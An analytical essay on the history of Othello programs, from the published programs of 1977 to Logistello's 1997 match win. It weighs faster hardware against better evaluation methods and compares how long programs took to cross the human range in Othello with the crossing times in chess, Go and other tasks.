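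Norelli and Panconesi (2021) report in *OLIVAW* that accomplished players generally consider Edax at least as strong as the best human players when it looks ten plies ahead. If those players are right, a program with good pattern tables, such as Edax or Logistello, does not need an especially deep search to match a champion. In 1997, Logistello already looked at least 13 plies ahead along every line.

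Norelli and Panconesi's own program, OLIVAW, trained its neural network by playing about 50,000 games against itself. In 2019 it played three games against Michele Borassi, a former world champion who was still in the top 50. It examined only 1,000 positions per move, about a tenth as many as IAGO, and lost 2–1. OLIVAW predicted a win in the deciding game until move 43, when Borassi spent more than a third of his time before playing c1, the only move that avoided defeat.

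The same version of OLIVAW scored three points out of ten against Edax at ten plies, which fits the players' opinion that Edax at that depth was at least at champion level. Both samples are small, but a program could come close to a former champion while examining very few positions, so reaching the human level did not necessarily require a large search of Othello's small number of moves. However, OLIVAW's network did much more computation on each position than IAGO's formula, and it had learned from far more games than a person could play.

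### What engines found at the 2025 championship

Engine analysis of human games also has to allow for memorized moves. In the first round of the 2025 world championship, Yusuke Takanashi, the top seed and a multiple world champion, drew with Shiku Shimomura. An engine found no mistakes by either player. Plowman (2025), president of the World Othello Federation, suggests in *The Catch-22 Perfect Storm* that both had studied the same line to the end with a computer and realized too late that neither could safely leave it. He considered such a game incredibly rare.

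A player who repeats a computer's moves from memory makes no errors on those moves, without working anything out at the board. The champions of 1980 had no engines to learn from, so the average error in recent games would probably underestimate the errors of the people IAGO and The Moor played.

The federation treats engine-level accuracy over several games as beyond any human. Plowman (2025), in *Official President's Update*, describes how it used Saio, one of the strongest engines, to investigate a competitor at the same championship. The federation concluded that in seven of eight consecutive rounds the moves were better than any person had ever consistently played, and removed the competitor from the event. The player's national federation disputed this, and Plowman promised an independent review. He published no disc losses, but his argument depends on even the best people, after decades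 of study with computers, still making enough mistakes for engine analysis to distinguish their play from a program's.

Chess players can also come very close to their engines' choices. *Exact, Exacting*, an article by the chess website Lichess, reports that in one world championship game Magnus Carlsen lost an average of two hundredths of a pawn per move and Ian Nepomniachtchi lost three hundredths. That was one of the most accurate title games ever played, so it is weak evidence about typical ones. Pawns also can't be fairly converted into discs, and most chess positions are judged by an engine's evaluation instead of a proof. These figures alone are not enough to conclude that people are worse at Othello than at chess.

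### The test of checkers and chess

If people lost to programs at Othello mainly because it is a small game, they should have lost at checkers first. Checkers was probably easier for a computer to search completely, since programs could play it perfectly before they could play Othello perfectly, as Norelli and Panconesi noted in 2021. Yet Tinsley beat the checkers program Chinook in 1992, eleven years after Cerf had called Othello programs equal to the best people. Althoefer considered Chinook better than every human player by 1997.

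Checkers suits human players better than Othello does. A checkers move shifts one piece and removes any that it jumps over, so players have much less to keep track of. Checkers players also had a far older body of analysis to learn from. With correct play, both games end in a draw. Tinsley and Chinook drew all but six of their checkers games in 1992, but Murakami noted that Othello games rarely end in a draw, so nearly every Othello game contains at least one mistake that changes the result.

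The comparison with checkers exaggerates the difference between Othello and checkers players. A checkers player can make a small mistake and still draw, but an Othello game is drawn only at 32–32, so even the smallest uncorrected mistake loses the game. Programmers may also have neglected checkers for years because many people believed Samuel's program had already mastered it. With more work, a program might have beaten Tinsley earlier.

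Both explanations predict that people would stay ahead of programs longer in chess than in Othello. Chess has more moves to search, its pieces are easier to track mentally, and its players had much more theory. Kasparov and Murakami lost in the same year, but this does not count against either explanation, because August 1997 was only the date of the first full match in Othello.

Logistello and Deep Blue searched to similar depths in their matches, but the smaller number of legal moves in Othello let Logistello do so on a cheap computer. Deep Blue narrowly beat the chess champion, while Logistello won every game against the Othello champion. Weak human play could explain the difference, but so could Logistello's exact endgame play, which Deep Blue could not match in chess. Thirteen plies also cover more than a fifth of an Othello game, so searching to that depth brings a program closer to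 the end than it would in chess.

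## Faster computers or better programs?

In 1981 IAGO examined about 10,000 positions before each move. In 1997 Logistello could examine that many in a sixteenth of a second. Faster computers account for part of the difference and better programming for the rest.

Experts disagreed about whether faster computers or better programs mattered more. Berliner, whom Buro quotes at the start of his survey of Logistello's methods, was discussing AI as a whole, and thought the most important trend in 50 years of AI was that computers "got considerably faster". Rosenbloom, discussing only two tournaments in 1980 and 1981, wrote in *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* that computing power had not been the main reason for success in computer Othello.

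### A thousand times as many positions

In an ordinary tournament game, each program had 30 minutes for about 30 moves, or a minute per move. At 160,000 positions a second, Logistello could examine 9.6 million positions in that minute, 960 times as many as IAGO. If each extra ply takes four times as much work, as it did for IAGO, the extra speed is enough to search about five plies deeper (4⁵ = 1,024).

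Other reasonable assumptions change the answer by a ply or less:

| Assumption | Logistello's positions compared with IAGO's | Extra plies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes per game for both | 960 times | 5.0 |
| The same, but also counting positions IAGO passed through | 720 times | 4.7 |
| Two hours for Logistello, as against Murakami | 3,840 times | 6.0 |

The second row is there because IAGO's figure of 10,000 counts only the positions at the end of its search, while Logistello's may also include the positions leading to them. Counting those for IAGO too would add about a third to its total.

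The estimate fits the depths the programs reached. IAGO averaged 6.3 plies, and five more would make 11.3, which is within the 10 to 15 plies that Logistello searched along every line.

But the hardware did not get a thousand times faster by itself, because the number of positions a second also depends on the program. Buro gives Logistello's speed on three computers, and he roughly rated the same machines against an ordinary 1990s PC in *Tournament Results*:

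| Year | Computer | Positions per second | Hardware rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | SPARC-10/M20 | 16,000 | 4 |
| 1997 | Pentium Pro, 200 MHz | 160,000 | 14 |
| 1997 | DEC Alpha/500 | 280,000 | 23 |

In 1997, Logistello ran ten times faster than in 1993 on a PC rated only 3.5 times as fast as the 1993 computer. On the Alpha, which was rated less than six times as fast, it ran 17.5 times faster. If the ratings are about right, Buro's changes to the program made it roughly three times faster on the same hardware. Dropping the separate mobility measures probably helped.

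Other programmers achieved similar speedups. Jan C. de Graaf at least doubled the speed of endgame searches on Intel processors by writing code without "if" statements. If programming accounts for only a factor of three in the speedup since IAGO, hardware accounts for the remaining factor of 320, or about four plies. Programming's share could easily be larger, but nobody seems to have run IAGO on a 1997 computer to check.

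The conversion into plies also assumes, wrongly, that both programs judge positions equally well and that a fifth extra ply helps as much as the first.

### Small computers beat large ones in 1980

The two best programs at Northwestern in June 1980 ran on microcomputers. IAGO, which finished behind them, ran on a DECsystem-1050, a large computer at Carnegie Mellon. The two worst programs searched seven or eight plies ahead on average, while the better ones searched only four or five.

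Searching three plies deeper should have been a large advantage, so the two worst programs must have judged positions very badly. They may have searched so deeply because their formulas for judging positions were simple and quick to calculate.

Deep search may still have helped against people. The Moor finished among the bottom three of the six programs, so it could have been one of the two that searched deeply. If it was, a program that searched deeply but had a poor formula beat the world champion, even though it lost to other programs.

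At Santa Cruz in January 1981, the programs in second to seventh place all ran on microcomputers, but this time the winner, IAGO, ran on a large machine. Rosenbloom had moved it to a DECsystem-2060 with more than twice the memory and given it a new evaluation function. IAGO's improvement since June therefore came from some mixture of the two changes, which he did not test separately. But Aldaron, running on a microcomputer, would have beaten IAGO if it had not made a mistake two moves from the end, so the larger machine did not give IAGO an overwhelming advantage.

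### What better weights were worth

The clearest measurement of a better method comes from the refitting of Logistello's weights in March 1997. Buro had the old and new versions play matches of 140 games at fixed search depths. The old version searched to the same depth as the new one, one ply deeper or two plies deeper. These are the old version's scores:

| Depth of the new version | Old version, same depth | Old version, one ply deeper | Old version, two plies deeper |
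|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 59% | 83% |
| 2 | 32% | 56% | 75% |
| 3 | 32% | 46% | 70% |
| 4 | 35% | 57% | 62% |
| 5 | 34% | 50% | 61% |
| 6 | 31% | 41% | 59% |
| 7 | 26% | 44% | 48% |
| 8 | 26% | 40% | 51% |
| 9 | 32% | 38% | 54% |

At equal depth, the old version never scored more than 35%. When the new version searched seven to nine plies ahead, the old one had to search two plies deeper to match it. Buro estimated that two extra plies were equivalent to a tenfold speed-up. If so, each ply takes about 3.2 times as much work, rather than the four times measured for IAGO, and the 960-fold increase in positions since IAGO would add six plies instead of five.

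With 140 games, chance can easily move a score by four percentage points, so the small ups and downs in the table mean little. The overall trend is much clearer, with two extra plies helping less as search depth increased. They raised the old version's score by 49 points when the new version looked one ply ahead, but by only 22 when it looked nine ahead. The advantage of the new weights at equal depth did not shrink in the same way.

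Each increase in speed seems to have helped Logistello less than the one before, while better evaluation of positions remained just as useful. The table covers only shallower searches than Logistello made against Murakami, but if the trend continued, the new weights were worth more than two plies of search in that match.

The experiment may also understate the gain because the new evaluation function was faster as well as more accurate, and a test at fixed depth doesn't measure the benefit of speed. Selective search had already brought a gain equivalent to a computer 25 times faster, so these two changes alone had the effect of a much faster computer, even if their gains partly overlapped.

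### Logistello against slower and faster machines

Logistello played in 25 tournaments from 1993 to 1997, winning 14 outright and tying for first in four. If hardware had decided these events, programs on faster computers should have won most of the other seven.

The programs that beat Logistello to first place in seven tournaments did not do so with faster computers. According to the ratings in *Tournament Results*, the winner's computer was slower than Logistello's in four of those tournaments and equally fast in two. In the seventh, Logistello used two computers, one faster than the winner's and one slower.

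Hannibal won four of the seven. It had a slower machine than Logistello's main one every time they finished near the top of the same tournament:

| Tournament | Hannibal's hardware | Hannibal's points | Logistello's hardware | Logistello's points | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Open IV, 1996 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 4½ | 7 |
| Paderborn, 1996 | 9 | 17 | 18 | 17½ | 20 |
| Internet Open V, 1996 | 9 | 7 | 14 and 7 | 6 | 7 |
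| Internet Open I, 1997 | 9 | 9½ | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Internet Open II, 1997 | 9 | 9½ | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| Internet Open III, 1997 | 9 | 11 | 23 | 10½ | 12 |
| Princeton, October 1997 | 13 | 19 | 23 | 22 | 22 |
| Total | | 79 | | 77½ | 90 |

Hannibal scored slightly more points overall than Logistello, on computers that were usually about half as fast. Most of those points came from games against programs other than Logistello. When the two met in the third Internet tournament of 1997, they drew both games, although Logistello's Alpha was about two and a half times as fast as Hannibal's computer.

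Logistello also beat programs with more computing power. At Paderborn in 1995, it won all 13 games on a machine rated 6. Keyano, running on eight processors with a combined rating of 56, came third with eight points. Keyano used the same eight processors in a 1996 Internet tournament and finished a point behind Logistello. The combined rating probably exaggerates Keyano's hardware advantage, because programs that divide a search among several processors usually repeat some of the work.

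In May 1996 the single-processor version of Keyano lost the first three games of a planned six-game match with Logistello, and the programmers called off the rest. Buro blamed Keyano's evaluation function and opening book. The first Paderborn tournament, in 1993, was an even fairer comparison, because the top three programs all used the same model of computer. Logistello scored 12½ points out of 14, and Keyano came second with 9½.

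These results are good evidence that the programs differed in quality, but weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase in speed. Buro estimated that a computer two and a half times faster lets a program search only about 0.8 plies deeper, an advantage that a better program can overcome. The record does not show whether Hannibal could have overcome a disadvantage of five plies.

Logistello's faster machine was not the main reason for its 22 straight wins at Princeton. Its computer was less than twice as fast as Hannibal's, which let it search about half a ply deeper.

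### Better methods needed faster computers

Some of the better methods would have been impossible, or at least very slow, on the computers of 1981. At its tournament pace of a minute a move, IAGO would have taken 21 years to play through Logistello's 11 million training positions. BILL trained on only about 72,000 positions from 3,000 games, but it had far fewer weights to set.

Testing also required a lot of computer time. The experiment with the new weights took 27 matches, or 3,780 games. At 30 minutes per player per game, IAGO would have needed more than five months of continuous play to finish that many. Rosenbloom could try only a limited number of variations on his weights, perhaps partly because of the computer time each one took.

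Tables also need memory. Letouzey considers BILL a key step because it used patterns for all its features. But an Apple II could have at most 64K of memory, according to an advertisement in the July 1981 issue of Byte. The tables for just one of Logistello's 13 stages have 167,265 entries, so they would not have fitted.

More computing did not guarantee better learning, however. Leouski describes an earlier neural network that, after training on 30,000 games, had learned that corners were valuable but not how to protect them. He designed a network that used the board's symmetry to cut the number of separate weights from over 6,000 to 313. It stopped improving after 3,500 games of training. When he replaced it with three networks, one for each phase of the game, the results were clearly better and steadier. At its best, his program won 54 of 60 games against Wystan, a program that measured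 mobility and stability.

Some improvements needed hardly any extra computing. In the 1986 discussion *Othello Game in C with Lookahead*, Lee corrected another programmer's recipe for an edge table, which simply averaged the results of all possible moves. The recipe left out two things that IAGO's table allowed for, the probability of each move and whose turn it was. In Lee's example, B is black, W is white and the corners are empty:

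```
  . B B B W W W .
```

The edge is extremely good for whichever player moves next, because that player can take a corner and capture three discs. The program calculates the table before the game, so evaluating the edge correctly need not slow its search.

### Old programs on new computers

The best way to separate the effects of faster computers and better programs would be to run IAGO and Logistello on a 1981 computer and a 1997 computer, then have the four combinations play each other and strong human players. Nobody appears to have done this, but two comparisons approximate parts of it.

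The best evidence that faster hardware mattered is Parsons's program, which Kling, one of the best American players, could no longer beat once he ran it on a newer computer. Unless his own play had declined, the program overtook him solely because the machine was faster. This is also the only one of these comparisons that involves a human player.

The evidence that better programs mattered comes from Buro's games on a modern PC, in which Logistello matched BILL while searching only three plies ahead, five or six fewer than BILL. By Buro's estimate, that advantage is equivalent to using a computer 300 to 1,000 times faster, or about as much as the increase in positions examined per move since IAGO.

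That figure is rough, because the games lasted only five minutes and an extra ply helps more at some depths than at others. But it does not depend on how fast either computer was in the 1980s. Most of the gain from selective search would be in addition to it, since a three-ply search leaves little to skip.

A complete test would also run the new program on an old computer. Limiting Logistello to 10,000 positions would simulate this, and would let it search about six plies ahead without selective search. It should beat IAGO easily under that limit, since it matched BILL at three plies and BILL was much stronger than IAGO.

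It might even have run on IAGO's own computer, a DECsystem-2060. A six-ply search needs the tables for only one or two stages at a time, and two stages have about 335,000 entries. The computer had room for 512K words, so the tables could have fitted if other users left enough memory free. The computers of 1981 may have been able to run a much better Othello program than anyone could train at the time.

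## How long the crossing of the human range took

The human range in Othello is the span of skill from a beginner to the best living player. Programs crossed it in about three years or about twenty, depending on which events mark the start and the end. There are five reasonable milestones:

| Milestone | Best evidence in Othello | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Beating beginners | A program with a fixed ranking of the squares beats beginning adults | By July 1980 |
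| Beating ordinary club players | No recorded event | Probably 1980 or 1981 |
| Winning a game against a champion | The Moor beats Inoue | June 1980 |
| Winning a match against a champion | Logistello beats Murakami | August 1997 |
| Winning almost every game against a champion | Expert opinion and eight straight wins | Probably by August 1997 |

The first three dates are close together because programs of very different strength existed at the same time. In the summer of 1980, one program beat the world champion, while many of the programs on sale played worse than a method that simply picks moves from a ranked list of squares.

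The second milestone is the hardest to assign a date to. By 1981 IAGO was beating everyone in its department who played it, but these opponents were not club players. Brockington points out that it is easy to write an Othello program that beats its programmer. In 1986 Lee, who rated himself well below the average tournament player, had beaten several programs that accounted for edges and mobility. Typical programs therefore reached club level years after the best ones.

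Logistello's eight wins against Murakami and Nakajima are too few to show that it had reached the last milestone, winning at least 99% of its games. A program would need about 300 straight wins to show that with 95% confidence.

### The programs of 1977 to 1979

Othello programs could play like beginners almost from the start. Frey explained why in the July 1980 issue of BYTE, *Computers and Education*. He studied five volunteers who had never seen the game, and all of them began by choosing the move that turned over the most discs. A commercial program by Tim Quinlan used the same rule.

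The volunteers began to doubt this strategy after a game or two. One learned most of the basic ideas about good and bad squares by the third game, and another needed eight. The bottom of the human range is therefore very low, and most people play better than that within an afternoon.

The earliest known published program, by N. J. D. Jacobs, appeared in Scientific American in April 1977, but its strength is unclear. Duda's program followed in October. He offered an "elementary" strategy for readers who could not bear to lose to a computer and a "simple" one for the rest. He expected them to tire of winning and start improving the program. The 44–20 loss he printed is the earliest recorded result between one of these published programs and a person.

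At the end of 1977 the magazine Creative Computing printed a program by Ed Wright that looked ahead. According to Frey, it readily played on the edge squares next to an empty corner, which often lets the opponent take the corner. It regularly lost to Frey's program, which ran on a TRS-80 home computer, even when Wright's ran on a Control Data 6600, a large scientific machine.

P. B. Maggs published a better design in the November 1979 issue of BYTE. His program gave each corner 64 points, each X-square −40 and most of the edge squares beside a corner −30. It looked two plies ahead, and once a player had taken a corner, the program stopped treating the squares beside that corner as dangerous. Rosenbloom's *A World-Championship-Level Othello Program* cites it as typical of the kind of program IAGO was at Northwestern.

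Frey then ranked the 60 squares that are empty at the start and had a program play on the highest-ranked legal square, without looking ahead. The corners ranked highest, followed by the edge squares two away from a corner, and the X-squares ranked lowest. This program beat Quinlan's program 57–7. Frey wrote that it would regularly beat experienced children, beginning adults and many commercial programs, but would be no match for a serious player.

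October 1977 is a safer starting point for the crossing than the date of Frey's program, because by then a published program was at least playing at a beginner's level. Frey's program is the first with good evidence that it regularly beat beginners. Frey had learned the game only about a year before the article appeared, so counting from his program would put The Moor's win a year later at most. But other programs had probably reached that level earlier without anyone recording it.

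### Three years or twenty

The length of the crossing from October 1977 depends on what counts as the end:

| End point | Date | Years |
|---|---|---|
| First game won against a reigning champion | June 1980 | 2.7 |
| Cerf calls the top programs equal or superior | Spring 1981 | About 3½ |
| Lee calls the best programs probably better | December 1986 | 9.2 |
| First match won against a reigning champion | August 1997 | 19.8 |

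Claims that programs crossed the human range quickly rely on one of the first two rows. The crossing naturally ends when the best program would score 50% against the best player, but none of these events marks that point. A first win usually comes before it and a convincing match win after it.

Chess ratings give a rough idea of how much time these definitions can add. Suppose a program gets its first win when it would beat the champion in one game in ten, and wins a convincing match when it would beat the champion in eight in ten. By the standard formula, it is 382 rating points behind the champion at the first event and 241 ahead at the second, a gain of 623 points. Levy puts the strongest chess programs at just above 1600 in 1974 and 2203 in September 1983, a gain of about 600 points in nine years. At that pace, the two events would be about nine years apart even if champions played programs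 regularly.

In Othello they were 17 years apart. Slower progress could explain the extra eight years, but so could the lack of matches.

### Why the years between are poorly measured

Levy could give ratings for chess programs because they played rated people in tournaments. His figures, including one of about 1850 for the best program in 1978, cover much of the human range. Othello has no such series. Programs did not play in human tournaments in 1981, Cerf declined a match that year, and Berliner's plan for one in 1993 was not carried out.

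Even if programs had entered American tournaments, their ratings would have been hard to interpret. Rosenbloom explains that the United States Othello Association based its ratings mainly on disc margins, so a player who won by less than the expected margin lost points. A program that chose a guaranteed narrow win, as IAGO did when it had time to search only for a win and not for the largest margin, could have won every game and still been rated below its actual strength.

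The best human players may also have been improving, as Buro suspected, so a program could have been stronger than the 1981 champion but weaker than a later one.

### Rated games on the Internet

The Internet Othello Server came closest to providing a common rating for people and programs in the 1990s, because they played each other there. The transcripts in *Tetsuya Nakajima vs. Logistello* show that Logistello's two games against Nakajima in July 1997 were rated games on this server, but two games provide very little evidence of anyone's rating.

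The server's open tournaments are more useful. *Tournament Results* covers 13 of them from 1994 to 1997. Colin Springer, who tied for second place in the first tournament, is the only leading player listed as an unaided human. "I.D. & Kitty", a person working with the program Kitty, finished in the top three in four others and once placed above Logistello.

These results suggest that unaided people were no longer competing with the best programs by 1995. The evidence would be stronger if the list named everyone who entered, since few top players may have taken part. Brockington's web page *Keyano (Othello)* (1998) recommends the server for finding the toughest opponents in the world, which it describes as "definitely not human".

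A later server had an excellent set of opponents for measuring human skill. *Programs connected to GGS* lists versions of Logistello that looked different distances ahead:

| Name | Search depth |
|---|---|
| ant | 1 ply |
| fly | 2 plies |
| patzer | 3 plies |
| viper | 4 plies |
| scorpion | 6 plies |
| OO7 | 7 plies, with the last 16 solved exactly |

All of them played rated games. The beginner's guide to the server, *GGS Othello Server Introduction*, describes ant as better than most humans. If so, a program with Logistello's tables could beat an ordinary player while looking only one ply ahead.

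Accomplished players rate Edax, which has similar tables, at champion level or above when it searches ten plies ahead, so an ordinary player and a champion may be no more than about nine plies apart. Logistello examined a thousand times as many positions per move as IAGO, which was equivalent to searching five or six plies deeper.

The version called patzer could also help with the date. In Buro's test before the Murakami match, BILL was about as strong as Logistello searching three plies. If patzer, which also searched three plies, was similar to the version in that test, its rating would show roughly where BILL stood among the people on the server. However, the guide gives only sample ratings, with ant at 1461 and a newcomer at 1720. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these programs with the leading human players.

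### Crossing times in other games

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has published the closest thing to a standard list of crossing times, a collection of pages called *Range of human performance*. It covers chess, Go, English draughts (checkers), the computer game StarCraft and the diagnosis of an eye disease, but not Othello.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the length of the crossing in chess at 49 years. The crossing starts in 1957, when a program was rated about 800, a beginner's level, according to a graph whose sources are unknown. It ends in 2006, when the program Rybka was rated 2902 and the best human, Kasparov, was rated 2851. The page does not count Deep Blue's win in 1997 as the end, because winning a match does not prove that a program is stronger overall.

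Nobody can apply that definition to Othello without a shared rating list. Applying Othello's two end points to chess is easier, because Deep Blue first won a game against Kasparov in 1996 and a match in 1997:

| End point | Othello, from 1977 | Chess, from 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| First game won against the champion | 3 years | 39 years |
| First match won against the champion | 20 years | 40 years |
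| Highest program rating above the highest human rating | Unknown | 49 years |

Othello programs crossed the human range faster than chess programs by both of the first two measures, but they took about a fourteenth as long by one and half as long by the other. Comparing Othello's three years with the 49 for chess would exaggerate the difference further, because the two figures have different end points.

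In Go, the crossing took more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). As in Othello, the early data are poor because programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings.

Grace also relies on a result from later that year, when a new version of AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against the version that had played Ke Jie. Grace reasons that if the older version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the new one should win more than half. Like the case for 1981 in Othello, this argument assumes that an advantage against a program also holds against a person, although Grace had 100 games and a match against the top player to work with.

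Estimates for other tasks cover different parts of the human range:

| Task | Part of the range | Years |
|---|---|---|
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| Limit Texas hold'em poker | Better than average to unbeatable | 18 |
| Recognising images in the ImageNet collection | Untrained person to trained person | 3 |

The figures for draughts and StarCraft come from AI Impacts (2020), and the one for images comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). The poker figure of 18 years comes from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a later project on five tasks that also leaves out Othello. The 18 years end in 2015, with a program that nobody could expect to beat. Polaris, a program from 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals, and ending with it would shorten the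 period to about ten years.

By the match definition, Othello programs took 20 years to cross the human range, which is fairly short for a board game but not exceptional. The crossing looks unusually fast only if it ended in 1980 or 1981.

A program can also win a match before it is the stronger player. Levy reports that in July 1979 Berliner's backgammon program beat the world champion, Luigi Villa, 7–1, and that Berliner admitted his program had been luckier with the dice. Othello has no dice, so a score like Logistello's 6–0 is much harder to get by luck.

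### How to settle the date

Researchers could still find out when programs passed the champions by running the old programs at their original speed. Buro's source code for Logistello is available, and the program played a match against Kenta Tominaga in 2002, after it had been retired. Buro could still run BILL in 1997. Rosenbloom published IAGO's formula and the method behind its edge table, so a programmer could rebuild it fairly closely and limit it to 10,000 positions per move.

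Testing an old program on the recorded games of each year's champion would be fairer than matching it against living players, who have learned from much stronger programs. At every position where the champion had to move, the old program would also choose a move, and a modern engine would work out how many discs each choice lost. Rosenbloom did much the same with the 1980 final, but he had to use IAGO as both player and judge for the first 45 moves.

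Scoring games this way is now routine. Othello Club's *Daily Games Top 10*, a page on a playing site, lists lost discs and accuracy beside players' ratings. Two players with almost the same rating, 2226 and 2206, are listed with 1.69 and 0.70 lost discs, so the test would need many games. If the difference between the champion's loss and the program's had a standard deviation of three discs per move, thirty games with 30 moves by the champion in each would measure the average difference to within about 0.2 discs. In practice the test would need more games than that, because mistakes in the same game are often related.

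The test should count separately the mistakes that turn a win into a draw or a loss, since a player who is far ahead can lose a few discs and still win. It would also favour the champions slightly, because they had steered their games towards positions they understood. If the rebuilt IAGO still threw away fewer wins than Cerf and Mimura, programs probably took less than four years to cross the human range. If IAGO threw away more, and BILL also did worse than the champions of the late 1980s, they took at least ten.
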